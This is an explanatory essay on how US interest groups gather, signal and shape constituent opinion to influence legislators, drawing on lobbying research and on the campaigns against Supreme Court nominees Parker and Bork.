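# How Interest Groups Use Constituent Opinion to Influence Legislators, from the Bork Nomination and the Clean Air Act to AI Safety Laws

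## How interest groups try to move legislators

An interest group is an organisation that tries to influence public policy without seeking to govern. In the United States, these groups include companies, trade associations, professional bodies, unions, and public-interest groups, whose stated goals would benefit people well beyond their members and funders. Legislators can help or hinder interest groups when they draft bills, consider them in committee, schedule business and cast final votes. One way to influence legislators is through constituent opinion, or what people in their own district or state think. Groups collect evidence of that opinion, pass it on to legislators, and often try to change it. They have done this in fights over Supreme Court nominations, air pollution and, since 2024, AI safety laws.

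Inside lobbying is direct work with legislators and their staff, such as meetings, testimony, briefings and draft text. Outside lobbying is pressure through the public, including letters, calls, advertising, protest and press coverage. Grassroots contact comes from ordinary constituents, and grasstops contact comes from locally prominent people whom the legislator already heeds, such as a hospital director or a large employer. Astroturfing is a paid or centrally run campaign that its organisers disguise as spontaneous public feeling. The disguise distinguishes it from an ordinary letter drive, which almost always uses a sample letter written by a central office.

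Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Nearly all voters can support a proposal even when very few are paying attention to it.

### The groups and what the law lets them do

Public-interest groups, which political scientists often call citizen groups, multiplied after the late 1960s. The Environmental Defense Fund was founded in 1967, Common Cause and the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1970, and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen in 1971. By the turn of the century, such groups were a large part of Washington lobbying. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) counted 329 citizen groups among 1,244 organisations active on a sample of federal issues, more than any other type. The average citizen group spent about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with over $1 million for the average corporation.

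American tax and election law limits what each kind of organisation may do. A charity, called a 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only as a limited part of its work and may not support or oppose candidates. Baumgartner and colleagues note that many nonprofits avoid politics altogether for fear of trouble with the tax authorities. An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), can lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main business. Its donors get no deduction, but it generally does not have to name them publicly.

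Most election money moves through committees. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, gives to candidates within legal limits. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Both camps in the dispute over AI regulation used super PACs in the 2026 midterms. Organisers often run a super PAC for campaigns alongside a charity for research and an advocacy nonprofit for lobbying.

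### Opinion that voters have not yet acted on

Most constituents never learn how their representative voted on most bills, but a rival can put an old vote into an advertisement, or a local newspaper can take up the story. People who had no view on a bill may then form a strong one before the next election. A cautious legislator who wants re-election therefore tries to guess what constituents would think if they knew about the vote. Political scientists call an action "traceable" when voters could connect a bad result to the action, and the action to a particular member.

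Congressional offices have crude tools for gauging constituent opinion. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021) draws on interviews with eighteen senior congressional staff in 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. One chief of staff described how the office sorted messages about the repeal bill into piles from people who wanted to keep the law, people who thought the bill did not go far enough, and supporters of the bill, then counted them. Staff seldom used polls on policy, because polls of a single district are expensive and rare. Instead, they logged letters, calls and emails in databases, and treated people who telephoned or came to a town hall meeting as stand-ins for those likely to volunteer, give money or vote on the issue. They tended to discount the mass campaigns that advocacy groups organise online.

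On most bills, nobody writes to the office, so staff ring interest groups to ask for their views, which the researchers call provoked petitioning. "We want to hear from somebody," one legislative director said. Eighteen interviews, fifteen of them in the House, cannot show how common each practice is, but they make clear why a group that can produce real constituents, or credibly speak for them, has something a congressional office lacks. They also suggest that the office's picture of constituent opinion will lean towards people who are already organised.

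### Exchange: money for votes

Many people suspect that lobbying is a trade in which groups give candidates the money they need to win elections, and legislators repay them with votes. If that were the main business of lobbyists, they would spend on undecided legislators and on those whose votes could tip the result, because allies would vote their way without being paid.

Economists still use this account to study trade policy, where the standard model is called "protection for sale". Serlin and You (2026) observe that it fits poorly with a large body of evidence on how lobbying works. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) explains the problems most fully. Nobody can enforce the bargain, so either side can take its share and then not deliver. PACs give most to legislators who already agree with them. The sums are also tiny. In one careful analysis that Hall and Deardorff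 cite, farm PACs bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and by $130 in 1990.

A softer version of the theory is that contributions buy a friendly legislator's time, which explains why the money goes to friends. But the typical PAC contribution was well under $1,000, and legislators receive thousands of them in each election cycle, so no single contribution could buy much of a legislator's time. Neither version can explain why legislators also give access to think tanks and public-interest groups that have no PAC and few members to mobilise.

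### Persuasion: information for the undecided

A second set of theories holds that lobbyists influence legislators by giving them information. In these theories, a legislator is unsure what a bill would do or where voters at home stand on it. A group that has researched these questions shares what it knows, which changes the legislator's beliefs and therefore their vote. The political scientist John Mark Hansen argued in 1991 that groups gain influence over legislators when they know constituents better than the parties do.

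An interest group gains by shading the facts, and legislators know it. Theorists have therefore studied at length when a legislator should believe a lobbyist. Information ought to be most useful to undecided legislators, so groups should concentrate on them. In 1994, David Austen-Smith and John Wright amended the theory to allow for groups lobbying their allies to counter what opponents have told those allies. In their model, a group still has no reason to lobby a legislator who is certain to stay loyal.

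Hall and Deardorff review studies going back to the 1960s that found lobbyists work mainly with firm allies, avoid enemies and rarely approach undecided legislators. Legislators can easily get information about a yes-or-no vote from party whips, colleagues, committee reports, local editorials and their own trips home, so one more lobbyist adds little.

### Subsidy: free labour for allies

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is a legislative subsidy, meaning help with research, drafting and strategy for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. To shape a bill, legislators must draft amendments, build a coalition, bargain and plan procedure, and their offices lack the time to do all of this. Lobbyists specialise, so they can supply the analysis, the speech, the count of likely votes and the text of an amendment.

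The model comes from the economics of household budgets. A legislator values progress on some issue A, say clean air, and progress on everything else, O. U(A, O) is the value the legislator places on any combination of the two. The office's time and staff set a budget line, which marks the combinations it can achieve, and the legislator picks the best point on that line. Exchange and persuasion change U, the legislator's preferences, while a subsidy moves the budget line outwards without changing U.

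Lobbyists who offer free help gain the most from their strongest allies, who put the largest share of any extra time into the cause. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on clean air. A lobbyist then supplies five hours of clean-air work for free. If the legislator's priorities stay in the same proportion, the office wants a tenth of the new total of 105 hours, or 10.5, spent on clean air. It moves four and a half of its own hours to other business, so the cause gains only half an hour. An office that already spends 60 hours on clean air would go to 63, which is six times the gain from the same help.

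A lobbyist's help usually works like a matching grant, growing with the legislator's own effort. A good idea for an amendment, for example, is useless until an aide drops other work to develop it and find supporters. Because the help means that progress on clean air takes less effort relative to other goals, staff spend more time on it and less on lower priorities.

Hall and Deardorff predict that groups will lobby their allies, especially committed ones and powerful ones such as committee chairs. Groups will rarely lobby undecided legislators, and they will leave opponents alone because they have no practical way to take staff time away from a hostile office. Groups without money or members will still get access if their research is good. Hall and Deardorff cite the political scientist Jeffrey Berry, who argues that a reputation for credible research is the main advantage of citizen groups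 in Washington. Lobbying will also change how hard legislators work on an issue but seldom how they vote, so a researcher who looks only at roll calls will understate its influence.

Hall and Deardorff still expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator cares little about the issue, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. These conditions seldom occur together, but they tend to just before the dramatic floor votes that newspapers cover. That may be why the public image of lobbying differs so much from the daily work.

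Under this theory, money in politics can be a concern even when no one is corrupt. Legislators work harder for causes they already believed in, and are grateful for the help. But groups that can pay for analysts and lobbyists get more of that extra work than groups that cannot, so Congress as a whole puts more of its effort into their causes.

### Outside lobbying as a signal of salience

Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) explains why groups also spend heavily on postcards, rallies and television by distinguishing popularity from salience. Legislators usually have a fair idea of which side their constituents take (popularity). They are much less sure how many care enough to remember the issue at the next election (salience), a number that varies from month to month. Letters take effort to write, so a flood of them is evidence that many constituents care. A group with indifferent supporters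 must spend far more than a group with angry ones to produce the same number of letters.

If that is right, outside lobbying should appeal most to groups with popular positions, since a group with an unpopular position would only draw attention to its weakness. It should also be aimed at legislators who underestimate how much their voters care. For the book, Kollman interviewed more than ninety group leaders and policymakers, on issues from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor, and compared the groups' positions with polls. Groups that broadly agreed with the public tended to use outside lobbying more, though there were many exceptions. Kollman's dissertation, *Outside lobbying*, had found the same tendency among some sixty groups. The result fits the signalling theory, but also the simpler explanation that popular causes have more supporters to call on.

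The formal model is flawed because it treats salience as a fixed fact that lobbying reveals, when a campaign of advertisements and letters can also increase salience, and is often meant to. Kollman acknowledges this flaw, and McickKissick makes it the central criticism in a review of *Outside Lobbying*. A legislator who receives ten thousand letters may be seeing concern that already existed, concern that the campaign produced and that will last, or concern that will be gone in a month.

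Hall and Deardorff add that such a campaign can change how hard legislators work on an issue as well as how they vote. They imagine that the American Lung Association has alerted parents to the effect of dirty air on asthmatic children. A legislator who already favours clean air will not vote differently but may work harder for it to win credit with constituents. An opponent may keep voting no but stop speaking out, to avoid being publicly associated with weaker standards. Only a legislator near the middle might switch sides.

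### The banks in 1983 and the gun vote of 2013

In 1982 Congress required banks to withhold 10 per cent of interest and dividend payments for the tax authorities, starting the next summer. The aim was to collect tax already owed on income that people often failed to report. Banks disliked the expense, so they ran advertisements, gave customers printed cards and urged them to write to Congress, which received about 22 million messages. President Reagan and Senator Robert Dole defended the law, but Congress repealed the requirement in the summer of 1983, before withholding was fully in place.

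Kollman's account explains part of this case, since few legislators had reason to think that savers cared about withholding until the mail arrived. The case also supports McKissick's objection, because the banks created most of that concern, and defenders of the law complained that customers had been led to think withholding was a new tax. It is debatable whether the campaign was astroturf, since real savers signed their own names but the industry supplied the words and the postcards. The banks also had other advantages, including a respected local banker in almost every district, so the mail does not fully explain their success. And although they were formally attacking an enacted law, they were defending the way everyone already received interest.

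On 17 April 2013 the Senate rejected an amendment to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online, although polls put support for wider checks at about 90 per cent. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, had proposed it after a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut four months before the vote. The amendment got 54 votes to 46, short of the sixty it needed.

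Salience is the usual explanation, and it is a good but incomplete one. Many of the 90 per cent would never choose a senator on this question, while a committed minority of gun owners, organised by the National Rifle Association, plausibly would. The smaller group could therefore be more dangerous to a senator worried about re-election. But most senators did vote for the amendment, and it would have passed under a simple majority rule. The vote shows that overwhelming approval in polls is not enough, and at least as clearly how much the Senate's rules favour opponents of change.

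### Money, opposition and the status quo

Famous cases are a poor guide to how lobbying usually turns out, because people remember them for being unusual. To avoid relying on them, Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations at random from federal lobbying disclosure reports, giving busier lobbying operations a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on, which produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the payment of clinical social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. They counted advocates who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", whether or not they worked together. There were 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40 per cent of whom were government officials.

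Money had very little relation to success. The correlations between an organisation's resources and its success were all below 0.10, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers compared opposing sides on the same issue, the side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions 47 per cent, neither distinguishable from chance. The side with more members won 53 per cent of the time. Support from mid-level officials, including committee chairs, was the only one of a side's resources that correlated with success on most of the measures, and it did so weakly. This roughly fits the subsidy theory.

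Which side wanted change did matter. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot, with significant changes more than twice as common as modest ones over the four years.

A weak statistical link between wealth and winning does not prove that money is useless. Lobbying is competitive, so a large effort by one side brings out the other, and the two may cancel each other out. In the fight over normal trade relations with China, the House Democrats' vote-counting organisation worked against the White House, three former presidents and much of American business. Rich and poor groups also work on the same side. Telephone companies that wanted to end a 3 per cent excise tax paid for the entire campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations to, in one member's words, "put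 a human face on this". Those organisations had their own reasons to dislike the tax, and the campaign failed anyway. Because allies win or lose together, such coalitions weaken any link between wealth and winning.

Money may also have had an effect earlier, by shaping the policy that is now the status quo or by keeping an issue from coming up at all. One lobbyist told the researchers about a close ally in Congress who voted as the lobbyist wanted but would not press colleagues to do the same, because he hoped to raise funds from the high-tech industry. A study of votes would count this ally as loyal and miss his refusal to press colleagues.

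The headline figure counts issues on which policy changed, but many lobbyists were working to prevent change, so for them a stalemate was a victory. The figure therefore doesn't quite support the claim that lobbying usually fails. Nor does it quite support the objection in Drutman's *Lobbying Yields Nothing?* (2010) that, on the same numbers, lobbying succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests how to reconcile the null result with evidence that a few powerful interests tend to get the policies they prefer. Total spending on the two sides can cancel out while the top groups keep winning, mostly by defending what they already have.

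The political scientist Christine Mahoney reached a similar view of the status quo by comparing Washington with Brussels. In *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007), she interviewed 149 advocates on 47 randomly chosen issues and found that the nature of the issue mattered much more than the political system. But direct elections with private campaign money in Washington seemed to produce winner-take-all results that favoured wealthier business interests, while Brussels produced more compromises.

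Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* gives figures on how often lobbyists in the United States succeed. They fully attained their goals 60 per cent of the time on niche issues, 33 per cent on issues that affected a large sector and 7 per cent on system-wide issues. On issues with two opposing camps, 70 per cent failed completely, compared with 30 per cent on issues where no one else lobbied. Of the lobbyists who defended the status quo, 81 per cent had at least some success, compared with 41 per cent of those who wanted change.

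Full success was also less common on issues with more press coverage, falling from 40 per cent on issues with no news stories to zero on those with more than fifty. These figures are weak evidence against outside lobbying, because they come from only 65 American cases and an issue that gets heavy coverage is usually also a large one with organised opponents. A group may also turn to the press because its private meetings have gone badly. To separate the effect of public pressure from the difficulty of the fight, researchers would have to apply the pressure at random, as a few have since done with calls and letters from constituents.

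## The campaigns against Supreme Court nominees John Parker and Robert Bork

A vote on a Supreme Court nominee is about as traceable as a vote in Congress can be. The president names one person, each senator votes yes or no in public, and nobody can hide the question in an amendment. Senators used to be less exposed to voters. State legislatures chose most of them until 1913, when a constitutional amendment gave the choice to voters, and the Senate usually debated nominees behind closed doors until 1929. In 1930, after a large public campaign, the Senate rejected John J. Parker.

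### Parker in 1930

Newspapers liked Parker, a federal appeals judge from North Carolina, when President Herbert Hoover nominated him. *Participation by the Public in the Federal Judicial Selection Process* (Ross, 1990) describes how two organisations then opposed him for separate reasons. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main union federation, objected to his 1927 ruling against a miners' union that had tried to organise workers whose contracts forbade them to join. The NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, objected because he had spoken against Black participation in politics while running for governor in 1920. Parker's defenders replied that he had only followed precedent in the miners' case.

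The Senate subcommittee received more than a thousand letters against Parker and 75 for him. Shortly before the vote, the NAACP held public meetings in Chicago and Detroit, which led to several hundred telegrams to the four senators from Illinois and Michigan. All four were Republicans, but they voted against the nominee of their own party's president, Herbert Hoover. The Senate rejected Parker by 41 to 39. Hoover later wrote that some Republican senators "ran like white mice" from the two lobbies.

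One switched vote would have produced a tie, so the campaigns could easily have decided the result. But many senators disliked Parker's views on race and labour regardless of the campaigns, and the Senate had just fought hard over Hoover's previous nominee before the public had time to mobilise. Parker's biographer William Burris thought the NAACP was an important factor but conceded that nobody knows exactly which senators it persuaded.

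Unions and civil rights groups used similar methods against two of President Nixon's nominees, Clement Haynsworth in 1969 and Harrold Carswell in 1970, and the Senate rejected both. In Michigan, opponents of Carswell handed out hundreds of thousands of leaflets calling on Senator Robert Griffin to vote against him, and wrote to members of allied organisations asking them to "write, wire or visit" Griffin. Organisers in Washington directed mail to the states of senators they thought they could persuade. But Senator William Saxbe of Ohio voted for Carswell despite a large volume of letters from labour and civil rights groups.

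### The coalition against Bork

In June 1987 Justice Lewis Powell, who had often cast the Supreme Court's deciding vote, announced his retirement. President Reagan chose Robert Bork, an appeals judge and former Yale professor, to replace him. Democrats had won back the Senate the previous autumn. Bork held that judges should follow the original intent of the Constitution, and that it contained no general right to privacy. The Court had relied on that right to protect contraception and, in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), abortion. Bork had set out his views in some 80 speeches, 30 law review articles and 145 court opinions.

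Within 45 minutes of Bork's nomination, Senator Edward Kennedy attacked it on the Senate floor. He said that in "Robert Bork's America" women would have back-alley abortions and Black people would sit at segregated lunch counters. Kennedy then asked legal scholars and advocates for women and African Americans to pressure other senators, according to *A Matter of Great Importance* (Lane and Schoenherr, 2019). Ross cites a newspaper report that several liberal senators encouraged the groups to mobilise from the start. The groups were therefore partly doing what their Senate allies had asked.

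DeGregorio and Rossotti (1994), in *Resources, Attitudes and Strategies*, listed 147 groups named in books about the fight, 94 of which opposed Bork. They then questioned staff at 59 groups, 30 that opposed him and 29 that supported him. The opponents had more paid staff, an average of 36 compared with 13, and worked together more. Twenty-four of them held strategy meetings with other groups, compared with 14 of the supporters. About two-thirds of the opponents combined inside and outside lobbying, while the supporters divided fairly evenly between inside lobbying, outside lobbying and both.

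Bork's opponents also polled voters before settling on a message. The Los Angeles Times' *Backers Blame Bork Defeat on Lobbying by Foes* describes a confidential report that pollsters gave them in early August, based on a survey of more than 1,000 voters. In the survey, 55 per cent thought the Supreme Court had about the right amount of influence, about a quarter thought it had too much, and 14 per cent too little, although President Reagan had assumed that the public was tired of activist courts. The pollsters advised that moderates would turn against Bork if they doubted his "fair-mindedness", and that his civil rights record was most likely to raise that doubt.

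This advice let the opponents present Bork as the one who wanted change. As Baumgartner and colleagues found in their random sample of lobbying issues, defenders of the status quo usually have the advantage. Bork's opponents were trying to stop a popular president from filling a seat, but they could tell voters they were protecting rights people already had.

People for the American Way, a liberal advocacy group, broadcast a 60-second television advertisement in which the actor Gregory Peck said that Bork had defended poll taxes and literacy tests. Planned Parenthood and the National Abortion Rights Action League also bought advertisements. The advertisements became the best-remembered part of the campaign, but only four of the 30 opposing groups in DeGregorio and Rossotti's survey bought any, compared with seven of the 29 supporting groups. Far more of the opposing groups lobbied senators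 directly (25) or mobilised their own members (26).

### Voters in the swing states

About a dozen southern Democrats had still not said how they would vote when the Judiciary Committee finished its work. The groups lobbied them hard in their home states. Ernest Hollings of South Carolina told the Senate that the head of the state NAACP had warned him to "forget the black vote" if he supported Bork.

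Richard Shelby of Alabama told the Los Angeles Times that the organised groups had cancelled each other out. Civil rights organisations had mobilised many of Bork's Black opponents, and activists had lobbied conservative white voters through fundamentalist churches. Shelby remembered much more clearly his conversations with professional women aged 35 to 45, many of whom leaned Republican and had watched the hearings. They told him not to vote for Bork. Patrick Leahy of Vermont said he paid little attention to huge numbers of pre-stamped postcards but listened to thoughtful letters and to people who stopped him in the street.

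Congressional staff interviewed thirty years later for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* discounted mass mail in much the same way. Shelby already knew what the civil rights groups and the churches wanted, so hearing it again taught him little. He learned more from voters outside either camp. Those women may well have seen the advertisements or read articles that drew on the groups' research, so the groups may still have influenced them. A senator could therefore respond to a campaign while sincerely believing that he had ignored it.

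### The White House's campaign and the hearings

Staff memos from July 1987, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Bork* folder, show how the White House planned to respond. One aide, Max Green, argued that Bork was not a conservative ideologue and that the White House should keep its more ideological allies out of sight. He thought that if the White House won over the middle, it could present the fight as one between the left and the rest of the country. Staff also tried a grasstops approach to Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, an independent-minded Republican on the Judiciary Committee, looking for Jewish community leaders in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh who might speak to him. They also recommended that the chief of staff address about 50 state presidents of the Farm Bureau, whose organisations covered 2,500 counties, the day before they were due to call on senators.

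Not all of Bork's allies followed this plan. Business organisations liked Bork but were reluctant to campaign openly. The National Right to Life Committee, which opposes abortion, had already asked its members to send senators "massive amounts of mail", and told them that Bork had called *Roe* unconstitutional. Meanwhile, Green wrote that nobody knew where Bork stood on abortion. Both claims could be true, since Bork could reject *Roe* without having said what abortion law he would prefer, but together they made it harder to present him as a moderate.

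DeGregorio and Rossotti describe the administration as remarkably passive in the early weeks, with no media campaign and few visits to Capitol Hill. After the committee vote, Bork's supporters disagreed about what had gone wrong. The conservative fundraiser Richard Viguerie said presenting Bork as another Powell had left activists with nothing to fight for. Tom Korologos, a lobbyist who advised the White House, replied that a more ideological campaign would have lost the moderates, though he wished the White House had worked harder and spent more.

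The hearings opened in mid-September and ran for about three weeks on national television. Bork testified for 32 hours over five days, followed by 62 witnesses for him and 48 against. Almost 40 per cent of full-time teachers at accredited law schools wrote to the committee to oppose him. Wyche Fowler of Georgia, one of the undecided Democrats, said lobbying before the hearings had little effect, but afterwards he "really started hearing from people". The committee voted nine to five against Bork on 6 October. He refused to withdraw, and the full Senate rejected him 58 to 42 on 23 October. Two Democrats voted for him and six Republicans, including Specter, voted against.

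### What the groups gave Specter

Lane and Schoenherr photographed the Bork papers in Specter's archive to find out what information each side had given him. They compared two briefing books from the White House, 23 from interest groups (nearly all of them liberal), and 72 letters. They used software to convert the photographs into text and a topic model to find words that tended to occur together. They set the model to produce fifteen topics for each group of documents and named the topics themselves.

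The White House books covered Bork's work on antitrust law, free speech and privacy, his part in Watergate, and his fitness to replace Powell. They did not discuss abortion, a word the groups' books used 634 times. The groups' books also covered civil rights and voting rights, which the White House had largely avoided, and compared Bork with Supreme Court justices. The letters covered a wider range of topics and expressed more feeling about Bork and the fight over his nomination, but gave less detail about his rulings.

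The groups read a record that a busy senator could not have read alone and picked out the parts that hurt Bork. This is the same kind of help as a legislative subsidy, but Specter was undecided, not an ally. Hall and Deardorff allow for this, since they expect lobbyists to try to persuade an undecided legislator when a public vote is close.

The study is less clear evidence of how groups differ from constituents. The letters came from friends of Specter, former representatives, law professors and national groups as well as ordinary Pennsylvanians. Lane and Schoenherr also left out everything handwritten, which probably removed many letters from ordinary Pennsylvanians. They also did not test whether the briefing books influenced Specter, for example by comparing them with the questions he asked at the hearings. Specter wrote that he had spent two weeks on his own research and that the groups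 had not affected his approach.

### The complaint that the campaign distorted Bork's record

Bork's defenders said his opponents had won by caricaturing him. Their clearest example was a Planned Parenthood advertisement claiming that Bork had upheld a zoning board's power to stop a grandmother from living with her grandchildren. The Supreme Court had decided that case five years before Bork became a judge, and he does not seem to have written or spoken about it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, pointed out the error.

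The Peck advertisement is harder to judge. Bork had opposed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which desegregated lunch counters, and had criticised the Supreme Court's rulings against poll taxes and literacy tests, so People for the American Way defended each statement as accurate. His supporters answered that he had objected to the Court's legal reasoning but had never favoured poll taxes or literacy tests, and that he had publicly changed his mind about the 1964 act. A viewer who knew only what Peck said would have thought Bork wanted to keep Black people from voting, but nothing in his record showed that.

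Senators who voted against Bork replied that they had listened to the man himself for days, and William Proxmire of Wisconsin compared the effect of the advertisements on him to "a butterfly's hiccough". Joseph Biden, who chaired the committee, said that all the groups' money could not have bought one day of the television coverage that Bork received. Other opponents argued that the Senate was entitled to reject Bork for his judicial philosophy because Reagan had picked him for it. Bork's supporters exaggerated too. The leader of the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian group, told followers that the future of America might be at stake.

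The length of the hearings rebuts the charge that senators were misinformed but, as Ross points out, not the more serious charge that they were afraid of voters whom the advertisements had misinformed. Polls weaken that second charge somewhat, because they showed the sharpest swing against Bork after his own testimony, and Ross cites evidence that the advertisements did little to change opinion. Opponents could also damage Bork without distortion, most of all by saying that he rejected a general right to privacy and thought *Roe* was wrong. The misleading advertisements probably did more harm to the quality of public debate than to Bork's chances of confirmation.

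### Estimating opinion in fifty states

To find out whether voters' views affected the result, a researcher needs to know what people in each state thought of Bork. National polls contain too few people from small states to measure this. Eight polls on John Roberts, nominated in 2005, included only nine people from Wyoming in total. In *Public Opinion and Senate Confirmation of Supreme Court Nominees*, Kastellec, Lax and Phillips (2010) estimated opinion in each state on ten nominees, using a method called multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP).

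The first step is a regression on the individual answers to the national polls. It estimates the probability that a person supports the nominee:

Pr(support) = logit⁻¹(constant + race and gender + age + education + age-by-education + state + poll)

The regression estimates each term in the bracket for that person's group, and logit⁻¹ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is "multilevel" because it estimates the state term partly from the state's own respondents and partly from its region, its share of religious conservatives and its general ideology. When a state has few respondents, the estimate depends more on those other facts and on how similar people in other states answered, so nine respondents in Wyoming cannot produce a wild result.

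The second step, poststratification, uses the census. Six combinations of race and gender, four age groups and four levels of education make 96 types of person in each state. The regression gives a level of support for each type, and the census gives the number of people of that type, so

support in the state = Σ(Nⱼ × θⱼ) / ΣNⱼ

where Nⱼ is the number of people of type j and θⱼ is their estimated support. Suppose that a state had only two types, 700,000 people with 40 per cent support and 300,000 with 70 per cent. Its estimate would be 49 per cent. Kastellec and colleagues ran the procedure once for support and once for opposition, then calculated support as a share of people who had an opinion.

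Bork's estimated support ranged from 39 per cent in Maryland to 66 per cent in North Dakota. It fell below half in 23 states, more than for any other nominee in the set. Samuel Alito, whom the Senate confirmed in 2006, was about 16 points more popular than Bork in the average state.

The researchers then modelled 891 votes by senators on the nine nominees who reached the floor. They controlled for the ideological distance between senator and nominee, whether the senator belonged to the president's party, the nominee's qualifications as rated in newspaper editorials, the president's approval rating, whether the president was in a strong position in the Senate, and the general ideology of the state's voters. The fullest version of the model also included a separate baseline for each nominee, to account for anything else that made that person easier or harder to confirm.

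Opinion in the state had a large effect in every version of the model. In the fullest version, a rise of two standard deviations in support had a coefficient of 3.1, with a standard error of 0.7. This multiplies the odds of a yes vote by about 22, enough to raise a senator's chance of voting yes from 50 per cent to about 96. Ideological distance had a larger coefficient (−4.1), the president's approval rating (3.3) and poor qualifications (−3.2) had coefficients of about the same size as opinion, and the general ideology of the state's voters had a much smaller coefficient (0.7). Opinion mattered most for senators inclined to oppose the nominee. For an ideologically distant senator in the other party, a move from low to high support in the state raised the chance of a yes vote from under 10 per cent to nearly 80. Senators who would soon face re-election were no more responsive to opinion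 than the rest.

Kastellec and colleagues also calculated how many votes Bork would have received if he had been as popular in each state as Alito later was. Their model predicts 43 votes with his actual popularity, one more than he received, and 54 with Alito's, enough for confirmation. The model also correctly predicted 93 of the 99 votes on Sonia Sotomayor in 2009, although it had not been fitted to her nomination.

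An earlier study by the political scientists Gregory Caldeira and John Wright found that lobbying affected the Bork vote, but found no significant effect of state opinion. Kastellec and colleagues have the better measure of opinion, because Caldeira and Wright used state averages and ignored geography. But their model does not include lobbying. If groups lobbied hardest in states where the nominee already had weak public support, some of the effect of lobbying could appear as an effect of opinion.

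The researchers also chose polls taken close to each vote, and by then some voters may have adopted their senators' positions rather than influenced them. A later experiment in New Mexico avoided this problem by telling randomly chosen legislators what their districts thought.

### Other explanations for the defeat

Even if voters' opinions sank Bork, the groups were responsible only if they created much of the hostility or made senators take more notice of it. If votes rise roughly in line with popularity, Kastellec and colleagues' figures imply that Bork needed about ten more points of support in the average state to reach 50 votes, with Vice President George Bush breaking the tie. A campaign rarely moves opinion that far on its own.

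Bork probably would not have been defeated without the Democratic majority. Democrats held the Senate 54 to 46, so he would have lost a straight party vote. Kastellec and colleagues estimate that Alito, who faced a Republican Senate, would still have been confirmed with Bork's poor ratings. Control of the Senate also gave the groups time. Biden did not open the hearings until eleven weeks after the nomination, and some Republicans accused him of waiting for the publicity campaign to build. But the majority was not enough by itself to defeat a nominee, because the same Senate unanimously confirmed Anthony Kennedy, whom Reagan eventually nominated in Bork's place.

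The polls best support Bork's testimony as the cause of the late fall in his popularity. But the groups had spent the summer telling journalists and senators which parts of his record to examine, and had guessed correctly that civil rights and privacy would worry moderates. Without that work, viewers might have paid less attention to an argument about constitutional method. Still, Bork's own writings would have led a Democratic committee to many of the same questions.

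Fifteen of the sixteen Democratic senators from the former Confederate states voted against Bork, and he would have been confirmed if eight of them had switched. Average opinion in those states gave them little reason to choose either way. Kastellec and colleagues estimate that support for Bork there was between 47 and 55 per cent, with 52 per cent in Shelby's state, Alabama. The views of Black voters explain their votes better. Several of the senators, including Shelby and Fowler, had won narrowly in 1986 with overwhelming Black support and a minority of the white vote, so they needed to keep the voters who most disliked Bork.

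Southern Democrats knew before the campaign that they depended on Black voters. Civil rights groups made the risk of voting for Bork more immediate by showing that Black voters were following this particular vote. Outside lobbying works this way when it signals to legislators that an issue matters to their constituents. Hollings received the bluntest warning on record but voted for Bork anyway, the only southern Democrat to do so.

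The groups probably helped to defeat Bork, under conditions that already favoured them. They drew attention to the nomination early, chose themes that worked and did research that senators could use, but no one has shown that he would have been confirmed without them.

### Nomination fights since 1987

Many advocates drew a simpler lesson from Bork's defeat, that public campaigns could stop a Supreme Court nominee. In *From Textbook Pluralism to Modern Hyperpluralism*, Cameron, Gray and colleagues (2020) traced how interest groups behaved before and after the defeat by reading every article in the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* on 52 nominations from 1930 to 2017. The newspapers named an average of 3.1 active groups per nomination from Hughes in 1930 to Warren Burger in 1969, and none for nearly half of those nominees. The average rose to 9.8 from Haynsworth to Antonin Scalia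 in 1986, and to 28.3 after Bork. For Bork himself, they named more than 80, the most for any nominee in the study.

Groups also changed their methods. Inside tactics, such as testimony and letters to senators, fell from about 60 per cent of reported activity in the first period to 12 per cent from 1987 onwards, while outside tactics, such as advertising and press work, rose from 19 to 51 per cent. Grassroots tactics, such as demonstrations and letter drives, were counted separately and made up another 23 per cent in the last period. Groups started earlier too. From 1987 onwards, 76 per cent of activity came before the hearings, compared with 44 per cent before then. Unions, civil rights groups and citizen groups all shifted in the same direction, so the change did not come only from new kinds of group joining in.

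Newspapers probably overstate the shift to public campaigning, because reporters see press conferences more easily than private meetings. Contact with the press alone made up 36 per cent of the recorded activity after 1987. DeGregorio and Rossotti surveyed the groups directly and found that most of Bork's opponents still lobbied senators in person. Groups seem mostly to have added public campaigning to their direct lobbying rather than replaced it.

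Before 1970, interest groups mobilised mainly when a nominee had a scandal or weak qualifications. Later they mobilised against almost everyone, and most heavily over nominees with extreme views, though Cameron and colleagues call this finding tentative because they had few nominations to compare. Supporters of nominees learned to organise too, and in the most recent fights about as many groups worked for the nominee as against.

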